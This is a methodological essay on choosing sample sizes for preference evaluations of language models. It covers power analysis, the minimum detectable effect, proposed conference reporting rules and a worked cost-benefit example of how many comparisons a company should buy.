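*The Judge Is Not Impartial*, the study of whether language models favour their own medical answers, used power analysis for judgments by models rather than people. Besides the 114 observations for a 65% win rate, it calculates that 119 pairs of scores give 90% power to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. The researchers then used all 620 questions in one dataset and 200 of the 217 suitable patient scenarios in another. The calculation confirmed that the available data were sufficient but did not determine how much to collect. Exceeding the required sample size is easy when the judges are models, which made 13,760 judgments in this study.

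The power calculation leaves out the study's main measure, which is how much higher a model ranks its own answer than other models rank the same answer. This hardly matters for the headline result, an average of 1.22 places with a 95% interval from 1.18 to 1.26. It matters more for the secondary result, where the researchers found no clear sign that self-preference changes with conversation length (p = 0.17), because the calculation doesn't show how large a change they could have missed.

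### Why a requirement would help

A non-significant result is informative only if readers know how large a difference the study could have detected. A finding of "no significant difference" after 170 comparisons is compatible with a 10-point margin, while the same finding after 5,000 makes even a 3-point margin unlikely. Once the study is over, a confidence interval provides much the same information and is more useful than any power calculation.

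A power analysis done during planning can show that a study is too small before anyone has paid for the data. Suppose a team can afford 1,000 comparisons and hopes to detect a win rate of 52%. The study would have only 24% power, so it would probably be inconclusive. The team could look for more money, wait until it has a bigger improvement to test, or skip the study. Card and colleagues recommend weighing the pros and cons of running such an evaluation at all.

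A power calculation also requires researchers to state their assumptions. For example, a calculation for 20 raters with 50 comparisons each has to include a figure for how similar each rater's own choices are to one another. Even if the figure is wrong, readers can see it and substitute a better one.

In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (AAAI 2025), Kraus and Kroll urge developers to adopt quantitative methods from the social and biological sciences, including sample size calculations. They recommend larger samples for tasks on which people are likely to disagree, but note that an unnecessarily large sample wastes time and money. However, they report no such calculation for their own case study, in which 80 people judged 50 questions to help a company choose between two chatbot filters. They argue that the 800 judgments were enough because subsamples of 100, 300 and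 600 looked increasingly like the full set. That would happen with any dataset, since larger subsamples contain more of the full set, and the subsample of 600 contains three quarters of it.

Low power increases the share of significant results that are false. Kraus and Kroll also write that it makes false positives more likely, but when two models are equal, the chance of a false positive is 5% whatever the sample size. Suppose a developer tests 100 changes, of which 20 are real improvements and 80 do nothing. At 80% power, about 16 of the real improvements and 4 of the useless changes will come out significant, so 20% of the apparent successes are false. At 25% power, about 5 real improvements and still 4 useless changes will come out significant, so 44% are false.

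### Objections and replies

Power analysis requires an assumed effect size, which critics often complain is a guess. Past results are a limited guide to choosing one. In the EMNLP 2019 papers, the reported differences between new and existing models had a standard deviation of 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, so there was no typical difference to plan for. Researchers can avoid predicting the true difference by planning for the smallest one that would change a decision. They must still guess how much raters differ, and that guess will remain a weak point until more researchers publish their ratings with rater identifiers.

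Another objection is that significance is the wrong goal. If two models cost the same, a company should pick the one that did better in its test, even if the difference is not significant. This seems right, and it is a good argument against requiring power analysis, but a weak one against requiring some reason for the sample size, because every other goal also implies a sample size.

There is already evidence that power calculations can become a formality. *QFrBLiMP* (2025), a test of how well language models know Quebec French, includes a completed datasheet, but the answer about power apparently still contains template placeholders. It gives the power as "X" for a comparison between models "X and Y". *JUDGEBERT* (2025), which studies how to measure whether a rewritten legal sentence keeps its meaning, has nearly the same sentence with a real figure, a power of 0.33. Reporting such a low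 figure is candid, but it seems to come from the observed results of the two best measures, and Card and colleagues warn against calculating power after the fact.

Mei and colleagues note that authors fill in checklists themselves and that reviewers rarely audit the answers. Requiring power analysis without checking it would probably produce more answers like these. Requiring the minimum detectable effect instead of the power would help. Authors can always reach 80% power on paper by assuming a large enough effect, whereas a reviewer can check the minimum detectable effect against 1.4/√n in a few seconds. Authors could still assume too little clustering, so the reviewer also needs the number of raters.

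Another problem is that models change faster than studies finish. A 25th system, Rubato, came out after the music researchers' listening study had ended. Mei and colleagues accept that teams working on rapidly changing models may reasonably put speed before thorough reporting. But power analysis takes little time compared with data collection. Card and colleagues ran their simulations in minutes on a laptop. If a deadline leaves room for 300 comparisons, the developer can work out immediately that a margin smaller than 8 points will be hard to detect.

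Human judgments can also stay useful after the models have changed. One automatic measure ranked the 24 systems almost exactly as the listeners' votes did, with a rank correlation of 0.97. The researchers then used that measure to score Rubato, which came sixth. This relies on the measure working equally well for Rubato, which has a different design from the other 24.

Stricter rules could also push researchers to drop human evaluation altogether. The share of papers using it is already falling. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* found human evaluation in 55% of papers on longer generated texts at EMNLP 2023 and 41% at EMNLP 2025. Requiring at least 80% power would make human studies more expensive and might speed up this decline, whereas requiring researchers to explain their sample size would add almost no expense.

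The best rule for conferences is probably to require any paper that claims people prefer one model, or like two models equally, to explain its sample size and state the smallest difference it could reliably detect. A study with 50 comparisons could still be published if it stated that it could reliably detect only a 20-point margin. Gehrmann and colleagues argue that evaluation practices will change only if reviewers hold developers to new ones, but reviewers have no say over results that companies publish on their own websites.

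### Other ways to choose the number, with one worked decision

Suppose a company has to choose between its current model and a new one that costs the same to run. It pays 33 cents per comparison, which is what listeners in the music study earned. Experts would cost far more. Each comparison comes from a different rater, so there is no clustering. The right number of comparisons depends on what the company is trying to achieve:

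| Aim | Comparisons | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 80% power to detect a 55% win rate | 785 | $262 |
| A 95% interval of plus or minus 3 points | 1,068 | $356 |
| A 90% chance of picking the better model, if it wins 55% of comparisons | 165 | $55 |
| Stopping when more comparisons cost more than they are worth | about 500 | $167 |

Setting the sample size by interval width is the natural choice if the company wants to publish the win rate, since the result is useful whatever it turns out to be. But this method doesn't account for the decision. If the new model wins 70% of the first 200 comparisons, the company could stop there, but the plan still requires another 868.

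**The chance of picking the better model.** Here the company simply takes whichever model wins more comparisons. With a true margin of δ, the chance that this is the better one is

Φ(2δ√n)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Setting this to 90% for a margin of 5 points gives 165 comparisons. The number is so much smaller than 785 because the company doesn't need strong evidence against a tie. If the models are equal, it loses nothing by picking the wrong one. If the true win rate is 52%, the chance of picking the better model falls to 70%, but a mistake is also less costly. This reasoning fails if switching models is expensive or risky, in which case the company should demand a clear lead before it switches.

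**The value of another comparison.** For this, the company needs two more figures. Suppose that the true win rates of its past candidates against the current model were spread around 50%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and that each point of win rate is worth $1,000. With no data, it might as well keep the current model. After n comparisons it can pick the apparent winner, and its expected gain in win rate, in percentage points, is about

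0.4 × 5 × √(n / (n + 100))

The 0.4 comes from the normal distribution, and the 100 is the variance of a single comparison (0.25) divided by the variance of the past win rates (0.05²). Even a perfect test would gain only 2 points on average, because the new model is no better half the time.

| Comparisons so far | Expected gain | Value of the next 100 | Cost of the next 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 points | $1,410 | $33 |
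| 100 | 1.41 points | $218 | $33 |
| 400 | 1.78 points | $37 | $33 |
| 500 | 1.82 points | $26 | $33 |
| 1,000 | 1.90 points | $8 | $33 |

The company should stop at around 500. The best number depends little on the guess about past models, staying between about 370 and 510 for any standard deviation from 2 to 10 points. If the models are usually close, each comparison is less likely to identify the better one, but the company also has less to gain. The value of a point matters much more. At $100,000 per point, the best number is about 5,400.

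For evaluation, the best criterion for setting the sample size depends on how the result will be used. Interval width suits a published win rate or a leaderboard, and a power calculation or an equivalence test suits a paper that makes a claim about which model people prefer. A developer choosing between versions of its own model can use the probability of picking the better one, or the expected value of another comparison if it can estimate the loss from a mistake.

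For training data, weighing the value of more comparisons against their price makes more sense than collecting them until accuracy plateaus. A developer with $10,000 to spend can estimate how much accuracy it would gain from more comparisons, more careful labels, harder prompts or a larger reward model, and buy whichever adds most, without knowing what a point of accuracy is worth in dollars. It can still use interval width to choose the size of the held-out test set, and the chance of picking the better version to decide how long to test two versions of the rater instructions.

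None of these calculations allows for bias, so if the raters' tastes differ from the users', the company may still choose the wrong model.
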